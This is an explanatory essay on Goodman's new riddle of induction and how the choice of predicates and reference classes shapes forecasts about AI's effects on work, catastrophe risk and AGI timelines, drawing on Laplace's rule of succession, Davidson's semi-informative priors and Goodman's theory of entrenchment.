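# Goodman's new riddle of induction and the projection of past technological patterns onto AI

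## Goodman's riddle and the question it raises about AI

The new riddle of induction is a problem in the philosophy of science about inferences from examined cases to unexamined ones. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman (1906–1998) raised it in 1946 and gave it its best-known form in his book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Goodman showed that any set of past cases fits many generalizations that conflict about the next case, so the past cases alone cannot settle which generalization to trust.

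Many forecasts about artificial intelligence rest on inferences of this kind. With past technologies, humanity survived, work did not run out, and the new machines spread slowly. Some forecasters expect these regularities to hold for AI, and others expect AI to break one or more of them. The two camps mostly agree about the past but disagree about which regularities extend to a technology whose effects have only begun. Goodman's riddle is the general form of that disagreement.

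### The old riddle and the new one

Induction is reasoning from the observed to the unobserved. Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* gives the example of inferring that, because bread of a certain appearance has nourished people so far, the next similar piece probably will too. The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the classic argument that no reasoning can justify this step. His *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* argues that a justification would have to come from either logic or experience. Logic cannot justify the step because a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction. One can conceive, for example, of something that falls from the clouds and looks exactly like snow but tastes of salt. Arguments from experience also fail, because they already assume that the future will be like the past, which is what needs to be proved. Hume thought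 only "a fool or madman" would stop relying on experience, but he concluded that this reliance does not rest on argument.

Goodman accepted this result and gave up the search for a justification. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), he regarded Hume's demand for one as a pseudo-problem, because nobody has a proof of deductive logic from outside logic either. Logicians accept a rule because it yields inferences they already find valid, and they reject an inference when it breaks a rule they are unwilling to give up. They adjust rules and judgments until the two fit together, a procedure John Rawls later named reflective equilibrium. Goodman held that induction can have this much justification and no more, and that the remaining task is to write down the rules for which inductions count as valid.

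Goodman's first example is a pair of generalizations with the same grammar. Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity gives some support to "all pieces of copper conduct electricity", but finding that one man in a room is a third son gives no support to "all men in this room are third sons". So only some generalizations gain support from their instances, and their grammar does not show which ones. Goodman called inference from examined cases to unexamined ones projection. He called a predicate or generalization projectible if its past instances legitimately support applying it to new cases, as those of "conducts electricity" do for copper.

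*Again With the Grue!* (Roberts 2014) distinguishes Goodman's riddle from Hume's. Hume's problem is what good reason we have to expect observed patterns to continue. Goodman's problem arises even for people who think they have answered Hume. Observations so far contain indefinitely many patterns, and these patterns cannot all continue, so something has to guide the choice among them.

### Grue

Goodman made the point with a predicate that he invented. Fix a time t, say the first moment of 2031.

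- A thing is *grue* if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue.
- A thing is *bleen* if someone examines it before t and it is blue, or if nobody examines it before t and it is green.

Suppose that before t a gemologist has examined five hundred emeralds and found every one green. Any green thing examined before t is also grue, so all five hundred are grue. If these observations support "all emeralds are green", they support "all emeralds are grue" equally well.

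The two generalizations lead to different predictions about an emerald that nobody examines until 2031. If all emeralds are green, it will be green, but if all emeralds are grue, it will be blue, because a thing that nobody examined before t is grue only if it is blue. The same observed emeralds and the same rule of inference have therefore led to two incompatible predictions.

Nothing depends on blue or on 2031. Anyone can put red or yellow in the second half of the definition, or move the date, and so construct a generalization that fits the five hundred stones and leads to whatever color one likes for the next stone. Roberts concludes that ordinary inductive reasoning, if it works with any predicate whatever, gives no consistent advice about anything. (He also points out that emeralds are green by definition, since an emerald is a green beryl, and asks his audience to overlook this for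 tradition's sake. Any other stone would serve.)

Goodman wrote that a thing need not change from green to blue in order to remain grue, but "All emeralds are grue" is commonly misread to mean that emeralds will turn blue at the start of 2031. Chow, who compiled Goodman's definitions from several editions of the book, takes the intended picture to be a world in which people happen to find the green emeralds before then and the blue ones afterward, with no stone ever changing color.

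Everyone, including Goodman, agrees that we should project "green" rather than "grue" onto unexamined emeralds. The riddle is to explain why, in terms general enough to settle cases where people do not already agree.

### Two replies that fail

Most people who first encounter grue object that a proper predicate's definition should not mention a date. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed a careful version of this objection in 1947, arguing that purely qualitative predicates are fit for induction and those whose definitions refer to particular times or places are not. Goodman answered that whether a predicate's definition mentions a date depends on the language one starts with. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic color words could define a thing as "green" if it is examined before t and is grue, or is not examined before t and is bleen. To them, "green" would be the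 word whose definition mentions a date. The two vocabularies are exactly symmetrical, so neither grammar nor meaning alone can show which one is fit for induction.

Not everyone accepts that the symmetry puts the two words on a par. A person can see that a stone is green without knowing the date, but cannot see that it is grue. This objection is harder to answer, but it depends on what observers can perceive, which the definitions do not settle. It also helps little with predicates such as "leaves people work to do", which nobody verifies by looking at a machine.

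The other quick reply is that emeralds will stay green because the future resembles the past, a principle philosophers call the uniformity of nature. But blue emeralds in 2031 would also resemble the earlier ones, since all of them would be grue. Things always resemble each other in some respects and not in others, so the principle has no content until someone says which respects count. Hume had already noticed a simple version of this problem when he wrote that nothing is so alike as eggs, yet nobody expects them all to taste the same.

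The emptiness of saying that the future will resemble the past is a bigger problem with technology, because the competing patterns are both ordinary. People still had work after each wave of machines. Machines also took over tasks once they could do them more cheaply than people. If a machine can do every task more cheaply, these two patterns cannot both continue. Forecasters who expect work to vanish and those who expect it to last can both truthfully say that the future will resemble the past.

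### From emeralds to technologies

Farming is the standard example of the regularity about work. *Artificial Intelligence, Robots, and Work* (Elliott 2018) reports that roughly 80 percent of the workforce was in agriculture two centuries ago and only a few percent is today. As one technology after another mechanized farm tasks, people moved into other occupations over the generations. Elliott finds it easy to imagine the same transition with AI and robots over a few decades. He adds that for a work-based economy, it doesn't matter which jobs remain for people as long as enough do.

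Two generalizations fit this history:

- Technologies leave people work to do.
- Technologies leave people work to do until one can do all work.

No past technology could do all work. The plough, the power loom and the computer each did some of it, so every one of them is an instance of both generalizations, as every emerald in the notebook is both green and grue. The conflict appears only with a technology that can do all work, and some people expect AI to become one. For such an AI, the plain generalization leads to the forecast that people will still have work, and the one with "until" leads to the forecast that they will not. The second generalization is a break hypothesis: it agrees with the whole record and departs from it for AI. (If AI never reaches that level the two do not conflict, and whether it will is a separate question, about engineering.)

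The parallel with grue is exact so far, but it fails when one asks how believable the odd-looking generalization is. A true copy of grue would be "technologies leave people work to do if they come into use before 2031, and otherwise leave them none". Nobody would entertain it, since the date has no connection with employment. This is a gerrymandered generalization, meaning that its terms group cases so artificially that its past instances seem to give no support to its next one. "Until one can do all work" names an ability that plainly bears on the outcome. Employers hire people for what machines cannot do, or cannot do as cheaply, and without that reason it is at least sensible to wonder whether the hiring would go on. The matter would still be open, because customers might want a human nurse or violinist regardless, and the machines might cost more than the people, but it can be argued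 on economic grounds, which the copy of grue cannot.

The blog Jabberwocking makes a short case that true AI would break the historical pattern. It responds to a commentator named Rattner, who cites the abacus, the Luddites and the pocket calculator to conclude that new and more plentiful jobs have always followed. The blogger replies that there has been only one genuine Industrial Revolution, and that one case is no guide to every later one. That revolution mostly replaced muscle and left people's brains in demand, whereas true AI would replace brains as well. The point about sample size weakens Rattner's projection but doesn't support the opposite forecast, since nobody has seen even one technology that replaced both. The case for a break therefore rests mainly on the point about muscle and brains, which is a claim about why work survived last time.

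The world has behaved like grue at least once, so break hypotheses also can't be dismissed on the ground that it never does. *Grue or The New Riddle of Induction* (Donnan, 2016) gives the example of xenon. Every sample of the gas that chemists tested before 23 March 1962 failed to react with anything. Donnan calls a substance "inertactive" if it fails to react in tests before that date and reacts in tests from that date on, so all the early samples were both inert and inertactive. The usual projection was that xenon would stay inert, but on the evening of 23 March Neil Bartlett combined it with platinum hexafluoride and got a compound, as the "inertactive" projection had implied. However, Donnan chose the date after the fact. Before the experiment, anyone could have defined a similar predicate for every day of the century. Nearly all of them would have been wrong, and nothing in the samples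 would have identified the right one. The example is a reason for caution in projecting a long unbroken record, but it does little to help forecast a particular break without a reason for expecting it at that time.

Critics of forecasts have used the riddle this way before. Slate Star Codex's *The Guardian vs. Induction* (2014) criticizes a prediction of decline starting around 2015 that relied on a model's fit to past data. The blogger judged that a soft landing and endless growth fitted the same data about as well as decline did, so the fit was no evidence for decline in particular. He said he was only eyeballing the curves, but the logical point applies equally to anyone who cites the fit as evidence for endless growth.

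### What a criterion would have to do

Work is one of four regularities in the record that bear on AI:

- **Survival:** humanity has survived every technology it has invented so far.
- **Work:** technologies that took over some jobs have left people other work to do.
- **Speed of spread:** technologies have spread slowly through the economy after their invention.
- **Rate of improvement:** the cost of a technology has tended to fall at a steady rate.

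Each of the four has rivals that fit the record equally well. A principled criterion would sort the projectible generalizations from the others using only what people know before the outcome. To be a criterion for induction at all, it would have to favor "green" over "grue". It would also have to give the same verdict however the generalizations are worded, since speakers of grue and bleen could otherwise reverse it by restating them in their own terms. And it would have to judge "technologies leave people work to do" by the same standard as the version with "until", without assuming that AI is or is not an ordinary technology, since that is the point in dispute.

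Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, adds two conditions on what counts as a solution. It must be a general rule, because a list of the inferences that scientists accept would be useless for any new case. It also cannot be required to guarantee future success, because that requirement is Hume's old problem again. So even if a criterion showed that one AI forecast is a legitimate projection and a rival is not, the legitimate forecast could still turn out false, as the one about xenon did.

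No solution to the riddle is generally accepted. Goodman's own was that people should prefer the predicates they have projected most often in the past. Roberts tries to explain what is wrong with the grue inference without distinguishing good predicates from bad ones. Scorzato offers a measure of how complex a theory's assumptions are, but concedes that seventy years after Goodman's book many philosophers doubt that any solution is possible. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* similarly states that there seems to be no rewarding general answer to the wider question of what separates good inductions from bad, though there are some interesting partial ones.

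## How one record of past technologies supports several forecasts

Forecasters who consult the record of past technologies often want a number from it, such as the chance that AI will prove catastrophic. To get one they need a rule of inference, and before they can apply the rule they have to describe the record in words. Their choice of words enters in four places:

- what counts as a case, since AI is an invention, a general-purpose technology (one that most of the economy uses and that prompts further inventions) and perhaps a rival to human intelligence, and the record holds a different number of earlier cases of each;
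- which property they project, since a technology can spare humanity as a whole and still ruin a particular society;
- what unit they count trials in, for example inventions, years or amounts of research;
- whether they attach a condition, as in "technologies leave people work to do until one can do all work".

### The rule of succession

The simplest rule for the purpose comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who illustrated it with the sunrise. Suppose a person knows only that the sun has risen on each of the N days so far. Dividing sunrises by days gives a probability of 1 that it will rise tomorrow, which is far too confident after three days. Laplace instead assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance of rising each day. He treated every value of that chance from 0 to 1 as equally likely at the start (an even prior), then adjusted for the days observed. This gives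 a chance of (N + 1)/(N + 2) that the sun will rise tomorrow.

For an event that has never happened, the derivation is short. Let p be the unknown chance of the event at each case. The chance of seeing n cases without it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so after n such cases each value of p gets a weight proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ. The average of p under these weights is

∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)) ÷ 1/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 2),

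with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The result is what one would get by adding two imaginary cases to the record, one with the event and one without, and then taking the plain fraction.

Now let the event be "the next technology is catastrophic", where "catastrophic" means, for now, that it ends civilization. No past technology has ended civilization, so n is the number of past technologies in whatever class the forecaster chooses for AI.

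| Class in which the forecaster puts AI | Earlier cases, none catastrophic (illustrative) | Chance at the next case |
|---|---|---|
| Inventions | 10,000 | 0.01% |
| General-purpose technologies | 24 | 3.8% |
| Technologies able to destroy civilization | 2 | 25% |
| Systems more capable than people | 0 | 50% |

The counts are illustrative, and only the 24 comes from a published count. Nobody has a census of inventions, and the two technologies able to destroy civilization might be nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, though other people would choose differently. A sufficiently advanced AI system would belong to all four classes, and every row uses the same history, yet the answers differ by a factor of about five thousand.

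People who expect AI to go the way of earlier technologies will find the top row natural, but most of those 10,000 inventions could not have ended civilization whatever happened. The harmlessness of the umbrella is unsurprising on any view of AI. Adding umbrellas to the count lowers the forecast all the same, and it should do so only if "technology" is a class whose members share their safety for a common reason. (There is also the awkward fact that nobody would be here to record a case that had gone the other way.)

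The 50 percent in the bottom row reflects no evidence, because the rule returns the even prior when there are no cases. A forecaster can get the same figure on any subject by adding a condition that no past case meets. For example, if emeralds first examined in 2031 or later are made a separate class, the rule gives a 50 percent chance that the first of them will not be green, however many green emeralds people have already examined. "More capable than people" is a better condition than a date, since it plausibly bears on whether people could stop a machine that was doing harm. But the rule gives 50 percent for both, so the reason for preferring one condition has to come from outside the rule.

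The 0.01 percent in the top row is the chance of catastrophe from a single invention, and the risk grows with the number of inventions. By the same rule, the chance of at least one catastrophe in the next k cases is k/(n + k + 1). This is almost exactly 50 percent for another 10,000 inventions and 49 percent for another 24 general-purpose technologies. A forecaster who uses the 0.01 percent figure for AI is therefore counting all of AI as one invention. Someone who counts each new AI model or application separately, and expects a thousand of them, gets 1,000/11,001, or about 9 percent, from the same record.

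### How many general-purpose technologies there are

The figure of 24 comes from *Economic Transformations*, a 2005 book by the economists Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar that covers the last 10,000 years. Their list runs from the domestication of plants to nanotechnology and includes the wheel, writing, the printing press, the steam engine, electricity and the computer. The figure matches the book, but its reliability depends on the definition behind it.

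The same three economists, Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, later reviewed the concept in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy* and gave six criteria. A general-purpose technology works together with a cluster of technologies that support it and makes possible many others that depend on it, some of which transform society. It has no close substitutes, is useful across most of the economy, and starts out crude. They acknowledge that membership is a matter of degree and that some technologies will always be almost general-purpose. They also treat each general-purpose technology as a body of knowledge, so the dynamo, the alternator and the transformer all fall under electricity and together count as one.

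Several changes to the list barely affect the chance. Bekar and colleagues describe biotechnology and nanotechnology as still emerging, and leaving both out because their consequences are not yet known gives 22 cases and a chance of 4.2 percent. They also hold that lasers, which are not among the 24, meet all six criteria, and adding lasers gives 3.7 percent. The economic historian Joel Mokyr (2006), reviewing *Economic Transformations*, asked why the list includes ships and the wheel but not the screw, the ball-bearing, the pulley or the lever. Adding all four to the original 24 would give 3.3 percent.

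A stricter definition changes the answer much more. Bekar and colleagues quote a description of scholars who recognize only two or three general-purpose technologies since the industrial revolution: steam, electrification and, with some doubt, information technology. The rule gives 20 percent with three cases and 25 percent with two. Bekar and colleagues have good reason to prefer the longer list, because they want to study how such technologies interact and replace one another, and two or three cases would leave little to study. But that reason concerns economic growth, and nothing in their argument bears on the risk of catastrophe. It would be a coincidence if the class best suited to modelling growth were also the right one for estimating that risk.

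### What counts as a catastrophe

The record is unbroken only under the most extreme reading of "catastrophic". Three-masted sailing ships are on the list of 24, and as Bekar and colleagues note, the trade they made possible included carrying enslaved people from West Africa to the colonies. For those people, and for many of the societies they came from, the technology was a catastrophe. When an event has happened s times in n cases, Laplace's rule gives a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) that it happens in the next case. A forecaster who projects "does not ruin a society", and counts the ship as the one failure, gets a probability of 2/26, or 7.7 percent, that the next general-purpose technology will ruin a society. Under a stricter reading, more of the 24 would count as failures and the figure would be higher.

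Even with the definition of a catastrophe fixed, the same record gives different forecasts depending on how the outcomes are divided. The rule as stated treats catastrophe and no catastrophe as equally likely at the outset. Suppose catastrophe is split into accident and deliberate misuse, and all three outcomes are treated as equally likely. After 24 cases with neither kind of catastrophe, each kind has a chance of 1/27, and together they have 7.4 percent, almost double the earlier figure. With ten kinds of catastrophe, the total is 10/35, about 29 percent. With ten kinds of harmless outcome and a single undivided catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe falls to 1/35, or 2.9 percent.

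### Counting the attempts to build AGI

The unit of counting matters most in forecasts of timing. Davidson (2021) gives a careful worked example in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on risks from advanced AI. He asked when someone would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human for no more money. He imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956, the usual founding date of AI research, and afterwards heard only how much effort was going into the field and that nobody had yet built AGI. He then asked what probability this person should give in 2021 to AGI arriving by the end of 2036.

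Laplace's rule gives an answer to this if each calendar year is a trial. There had been 64 failures by the end of 2020 and there were 16 trials to come, so the chance of a success among those 16 is 16/81, or 20 percent. Davidson rejected this figure because the rule starts from an even prior, which implies a 50 percent chance that researchers would build AGI in their first year of work and a 91 percent chance within ten years. That starting point is so optimistic that the estimate is still too high after 64 failures.

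He therefore replaced the initial 1/2 with a first-trial probability, the chance of success assigned before any evidence comes in, which has to be argued for. If it is 1/N, then after n failures the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(N + n). This is the version he favored, though another parameter, which he calls the number of virtual successes, controls how fast failures lower the estimate. He illustrates the rule with a traveler who has spent ten dry days in an unfamiliar country. If she initially gave rain a 1/2 chance on any given day, her estimate falls to 1/12. If she began at 1/50, it falls only to 1/60, because she already expected dry weather. The chance of at least one success in the next k trials is k/(N + n + k − 1), which reduces to Laplace's answer when N is 2.

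Davidson's preferred first-trial probability was 1/300 a year, which gives even odds of success within the first 299 years. To reach it, he again had to choose classes of cases. Eleven ambitious goals that scientific fields achieved took a median of 75 years, which suggests a figure between 1/300 and 1/50, depending on how far one corrects for having listed only successes. Notable mathematical conjectures have about a 1/170 chance of being settled in any year after they are posed. Developments that transformed work and society have been so rare that he took 1/130 as a ceiling. He called all these arguments fairly weak. Under the formula, 1/50 gives a 12 percent chance of success by 2036, 1/300 gives 4.2 percent, and 1/3000, the lowest figure he thought anyone could easily defend, gives 0.5 percent.

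He then changed the unit but kept the same fact, that nobody had built AGI by the end of 2020. In one version, a trial was a 1 percent increase in the total years of work AI researchers had ever done. He set the first-trial probability so that a field growing at a typical 4.3 percent a year would get the same forecast as before. AI research had been growing at about 11 percent a year, judging by its published papers, so each calendar year contained roughly two and a half times as many trials as a year in a typical field. In effect, the 64 years of failure count as about 159 and the 16 years ahead as about 40. The extra failures lower the forecast and the extra future attempts raise it, but with a starting probability as low as 1/300, the future attempts have the larger effect, and the forecast rises from 4 percent to 8.

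In another version a trial was a 1 percent increase in the largest amount of computation that anyone had used to develop a single AI system. The number of trials by 2036 then depends on a forecast of spending. If the most expensive project grew from the $4.6 million or so that GPT-3, a language model of 2020, had cost to $100 million, Davidson's central settings gave 7 percent, and if it grew to $100 billion they gave 13 percent. He also brought in estimates of the computation done by a human brain and by evolution, and partly because these made a later starting date more natural, his central figure for this unit rose to 15 percent. His summary table gives the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 under each unit, with the first-trial probability set low, central or high:

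| Unit in which trials are counted | Low | Central | High | High, counting failures only from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Further adjustments lowered the central figure for computation to 13 percent. After he combined the units and gave some weight to AGI being impossible, his central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 8 percent, with a range from 1 to 18 percent.

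Forecasters can also count in other units. A commenter on the forum post *Report on Semi-informative priors for AI timelines* suggested counting the people who take an interest in when AI will arrive. If their number keeps doubling until AI arrives, about half of all such people will live during the final doubling, and a randomly chosen one should expect to be near the end. Treating the forecaster as a random member of this group moves the forecast much closer to the present without using any fact about AI research.

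Davidson's figures are now mainly of historical interest. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report that prediction markets and models based on trends in computation now put their central estimates for AGI in the 2030s. That implies roughly even odds by some date in that decade, whereas Davidson gave 8 percent by the end of 2036. (Language models drafted most of the review, and researchers checked and revised it.) Davidson deliberately left out all evidence about how close AI systems had come to AGI, so the comparison is not a simple test of his method. He thought the omission made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems of the time fell far short. But over the next five years, as evidence about newer systems came in, forecasts moved earlier.

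The newer forecasts also depend on the terms they use. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labor. Part of the gap is real, since automating all labor also requires businesses to adopt the machines. But framing alone can also shift the answer to a question about the same milestone by ten to fifteen years.

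### When the choice of terms changes a decision

Some dependence on terms is harmless, such as dependence on the length of a trial. Davidson objected to Laplace's rule partly because it puts the chance of AGI within the first ten years of research at 83 percent with two-year trials, 91 percent with one-year trials and 99 percent with monthly ones. But he was asking about the chance of AGI by 2036, and for that the rule gives 19.5, 19.8 and 20.0 percent with the same three trial lengths. The length hardly matters there because many trials have already passed and the even prior has lost most of its influence. Davidson's remedy works for both questions. He suggests fixing the chance of success over some period, such as 10 percent in the first twenty years, and calculating the first-trial probability from it. Dividing the period into more trials then lowers each trial's chance of success, which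 offsets the larger number of trials.

That remedy partly answers a commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, who argued that a "first trial" is not clear-cut and has no sensible probability, and called the framework useless. A forecaster who only has to judge the odds over decades doesn't need to identify the first trial. The forecaster must still choose when the attempts began, and how much that choice matters depends on the other settings. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, counting from 1945, 1956 or 2000 gives a forecast of 4.1, 4.2 or 4.8 percent. With 1/50, the same dates give 11, 12 and 19 percent. Counting from 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have been trying to automate their work since then, lowers the forecast to about 0.2 percent whatever the first-trial probability. Davidson replied that technology moved far more slowly in the ancient world,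 so an ancient year should count as only a fraction of a modern one. Weighted this way, the seven thousand years before 1956 amount to between 139 and 220 trials, and with 1/300 the forecast rises to about 3 percent. The difference in the rate of progress is a reason to prefer this way of counting.

Whether a remaining difference between forecasts matters depends on what they are used for. If a precaution would certainly prevent a catastrophe and costs a hundredth as much as the catastrophe would, it is worth taking when the chance of catastrophe is above 1 percent. Every count of general-purpose technologies so far, from 2 to 28, gives a chance above that, so people who disagree about whether to count lasers or the screw can agree to take the precaution. If it costs a tenth as much as the catastrophe, the threshold rises to 10 percent. Those who count 22 or 28 technologies will then both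 decline, but those who count only steam, electricity and information technology will still take it. A forecaster who counts all 10,000 inventions, and treats AI as one more, will decline in both cases.

Timing forecasts can be sorted in the same way. Sarma and colleagues compare AGI to a war over Taiwan, for which governments prepare without first agreeing on its probability. A government may therefore need the same contingency plan whether the chance of AGI by 2036 is 1 percent or 18 percent. They also suggest that governments can adjust workforce policy as effects on jobs appear, which makes the exact date less important. The date matters a great deal for institutions that take ten years to build. A government that puts the chance of AGI by the mid-2030s at 4 percent can start building them slowly, but one that puts it at 50 percent can't.

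More history of the usual kind would do little to settle the disagreements that do matter. One more harmless general-purpose technology would lower the 3.8 percent forecast to 3.7 percent, and one more harmless invention would not visibly change the 0.01 percent forecast, so the gap between them would stay almost the same. A single harmless system more capable than people would lower the 50 percent forecast to 33 percent. But that evidence would come only after people had built such a system, and the forecast was meant to help them decide whether to build it.

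## Goodman's own answer, the entrenchment of predicates

Laplace's rule turns any class of cases into a forecast, so we need another way to choose which classes to use. In the last chapter of *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, Goodman based his answer on how people have reasoned in the past. English speakers have projected "green" countless times and "grue" practically never, and Goodman held that this history makes "green" the right predicate to project onto the next emerald.

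Many philosophers find the proposal disappointing, partly because it does not explain why acceptable inductions deserve trust. Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, calls that task justification and distinguishes it from demarcation, which is stating a rule that sorts acceptable inductions from unacceptable ones. Goodman had given up on justification in this sense, so the fair test of his theory is whether it sorts inductions well.

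### The rules of projection

The procedure applies to hypotheses of the form "all Fs are Gs". It first discards those that the evidence already disqualifies. To stay in contention, a hypothesis has to meet three conditions:

- It is *supported*: at least one examined case fits it. "All machines that can do every job leave people without work" fails here, because nobody has examined such a machine, and the opposite hypothesis about the same machines fails for the same reason.
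- It is *unviolated*: no examined case contradicts it. "Every technology gets cheaper as people build more of it" fails, since the cost of building nuclear power plants in the United States rose as utilities built more of them.
- It is *unexhausted*: the evidence leaves some cases open. "All technologies in general use by 1900 left people work to do" drops out once someone has checked every one of them, and it implies nothing about AI anyway.

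"All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" both meet these conditions, and they conflict. Goodman uses entrenchment to choose between them. A predicate is entrenched to the extent that people have projected it, or another predicate that picks out the same things. One hypothesis overrides a conflicting one if its F or its G is much better entrenched than the rival's, and its other predicate is at least as well entrenched. Both hypotheses have "emerald" as their F, and "green" is far better entrenched than "grue", so the green hypothesis overrides the grue one.

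Goodman sorts hypotheses into three classes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A hypothesis is projectible if it meets the three conditions and a better entrenched hypothesis overrides each one that conflicts with it. It is unprojectible if it fails a condition or a rival overrides it. It is nonprojectible if it and a conflicting hypothesis both meet the conditions and nothing overrides either.

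Only two of the four regularities about technology reach the stage where entrenchment breaks the tie. "Technologies have spread slowly" and "costs have tended to fall" describe what usually happens. If they are rewritten as "all Fs are Gs", a single technology that spread fast or grew more expensive refutes them. If they are left as tendencies, they tolerate exceptions, so the test of being unviolated hardly applies. People assert the regularities about survival and work without exceptions, so Goodman's rules suit those two better.

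### What counts as entrenchment

Entrenchment differs from familiarity, because people can use a word often but seldom generalize with it. Goodman counted the projections people have actually made, whether or not they came out true or were even reasonable at the time. The count is rough, since the line between projecting a predicate and merely using it is, as he admitted, inexact.

The count of past projections belongs to the class of things a word covers. Nineteenth-century manufacturers wrote about "self-acting" machinery, and "automation" became common only after the Second World War. To the extent that the two terms cover the same machines, every generalization about self-acting looms counts toward the entrenchment of "automated". Nobody can make an old class look new by renaming it, or give a new class a history by borrowing an old word for it. The criterion's verdict therefore does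 not depend on wording, as the riddle requires.

A rule that relied only on past use would be unfair to every new scientific term, so Goodman allowed a predicate to inherit entrenchment. Suppose engineers have just built the first industrial robots, and nobody has yet generalized about them. The predicate "kind of machine" applies to the class of industrial robots taken as a whole, and people have projected "kind of machine" many times. Goodman called a predicate of this sort a parent. "Industrial robot" inherits some standing from its parent, and an equally new but arbitrary predicate such as "robot or teapot" has no comparable parent. (Goodman also let overhypotheses, which are generalizations about families of generalizations, affect how strongly the evidence supports a particular one.)

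### Five terms from the debate about AI

Nobody has counted the projections of the terms that forecasters apply to AI, but their histories differ enough for a rough ranking.

| Predicate | History of projection | Entrenchment |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | Centuries of generalizations by owners, workers and insurers about wear, accidents and saved labor | Very strong |
| Automation | Common since the 1940s, with an earlier history under other names | Strong |
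| General-purpose technology | Mostly economists, since the 1990s | Weak, and split among several classes |
| Artificial general intelligence | Many uses, but no undisputed instance to project from | Almost none |
| Task a model can complete | Constant projection by AI developers and testers, nearly all of it recent | Moderate and rising |

It is hard to say how entrenched "general-purpose technology" is, because entrenchment belongs to a class and economists disagree about which class the term names. Generalizations about steam, electricity and computers add to the entrenchment of one class, while generalizations about the 24 technologies listed by Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar add to that of another. The term may therefore have been projected fairly often even though no single class it has named is well entrenched.

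"Artificial general intelligence" shows the difference between use and projection most clearly. Thousands of articles contain the term, but projection needs examined instances, and people do not agree that anyone has built an AGI. Most sentences about AGI speculate about a first case, and Goodman does not count these as projections. Oddly, if entrenchment belongs to classes and nobody ever builds an AGI, the term is exactly as entrenched as "unicorn", because both pick out the empty class.

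"Task a model can complete" describes tasks, while the other four predicates describe technologies. Developers project it whenever they infer from a model's success on a sample of tasks that the model will succeed on similar ones. Its history of projection is short but growing quickly, which is awkward for Goodman's criterion. As more people use the predicate this way, it becomes more entrenched, and a hypothesis that contains it may stop losing to older rivals even if no one has learned anything new about what AI systems can do.

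The ranking also depends on whose projections count. Dorst describes entrenchment as a history of use in "our linguistic community", and for emeralds that community is easy to identify. For AI, labor economists and machine-learning researchers both speak English but routinely project different predicates. "Machine" is much better entrenched than "task a model can complete" among all English speakers, but it might not be among AI researchers over the past five years. Goodman's rules don't specify which count to use, and each profession will find that its own history favors the vocabulary it already uses.

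### The verdict on work

In Goodman's form, the plain generalization about work is "every technology leaves people work to do". The break hypothesis is "every technology leaves people work to do if it cannot do all work, and otherwise leaves them none". Both are supported, unviolated and unexhausted, and they conflict over any technology that can do all work.

Both hypotheses have "technology" as their F, so we need to compare only their Gs. People have projected "leaves people work to do" for generations, usually to reassure workers whose jobs a new machine threatened. The longer predicate has appeared mainly in arguments about advanced automation and AI. The plain generalization therefore overrides the break hypothesis, which is unprojectible.

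Goodman's rule would also reject the break hypothesis, for the same reason, if the hypothesis said "if they come into use before 2031, and otherwise leave them none". It would be right to reject this arbitrary copy of grue. However, it also rejects the version that people actually defend, and it cannot distinguish the two, even though being able to do all work plainly bears on whether employers hire people.

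A defender of the break can do better by restating that reason as a separate hypothesis: "machines take over every task that they do more cheaply than people". Its words are old, and mill owners and farmers relied on it whenever they bought equipment to save on wages. If a machine could do every task more cheaply, this hypothesis would imply that people had no work left, while the plain generalization would imply that they did. Neither hypothesis is much better entrenched than the other, so neither overrides the other. Both become nonprojectible, and Goodman's rule then supports neither the forecast that people will still have work nor the forecast that they will not.

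This draw holds only if a concert and a recording are different tasks. People still pay to hear musicians, although a recording costs far less than a concert. If the two are the same task, the new hypothesis is violated and drops out, and the plain generalization wins. If they are different tasks, because audiences pay partly for the presence of the performers, the hypothesis survives. But then there may be some tasks that no machine can do, and the conflict may never arise. The question is now what customers want, and entrenchment does not help answer it.

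### A bias toward continuity

The result for work follows from the form of break hypotheses, each of which sets AI apart by a condition that no past technology has met. People seldom generalize about a condition before they have come across something that meets it, so the predicate that contains it is nearly always poorly entrenched. The plain generalization therefore overrides the break hypothesis, whatever the condition is and whether or not the old pattern will continue. In the same way, "technologies do not end humanity" overrides "technologies do not end humanity until one is more capable than people".

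Goodman's rule would have given the wrong answer in 1944. No single bomb had yet destroyed a city, and the hypothesis "no single bomb destroys a city" was supported, unviolated and unexhausted. Its predicates were ordinary ones with long histories. The rival hypothesis, "no single bomb destroys a city until one draws its energy from splitting atomic nuclei", contained a condition that hardly anyone had projected. Under Goodman's rule, the rival would have been unprojectible a year before Hiroshima.

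The physicists who built the bomb had a better argument than the rival as stated. They had measured the energy a splitting uranium nucleus releases, and they could calculate what a few pounds of the metal would do. That calculation used "energy" and "mass", which are about as well entrenched as any predicates in physics. So Goodman could reply that the old generalization about bombs conflicted with an equally entrenched one about energy, and that neither overrode the other, as in the case of work. This is better than a confident wrong answer, but it doesn't account for the good reason the physicists had to think a city-destroying bomb possible.

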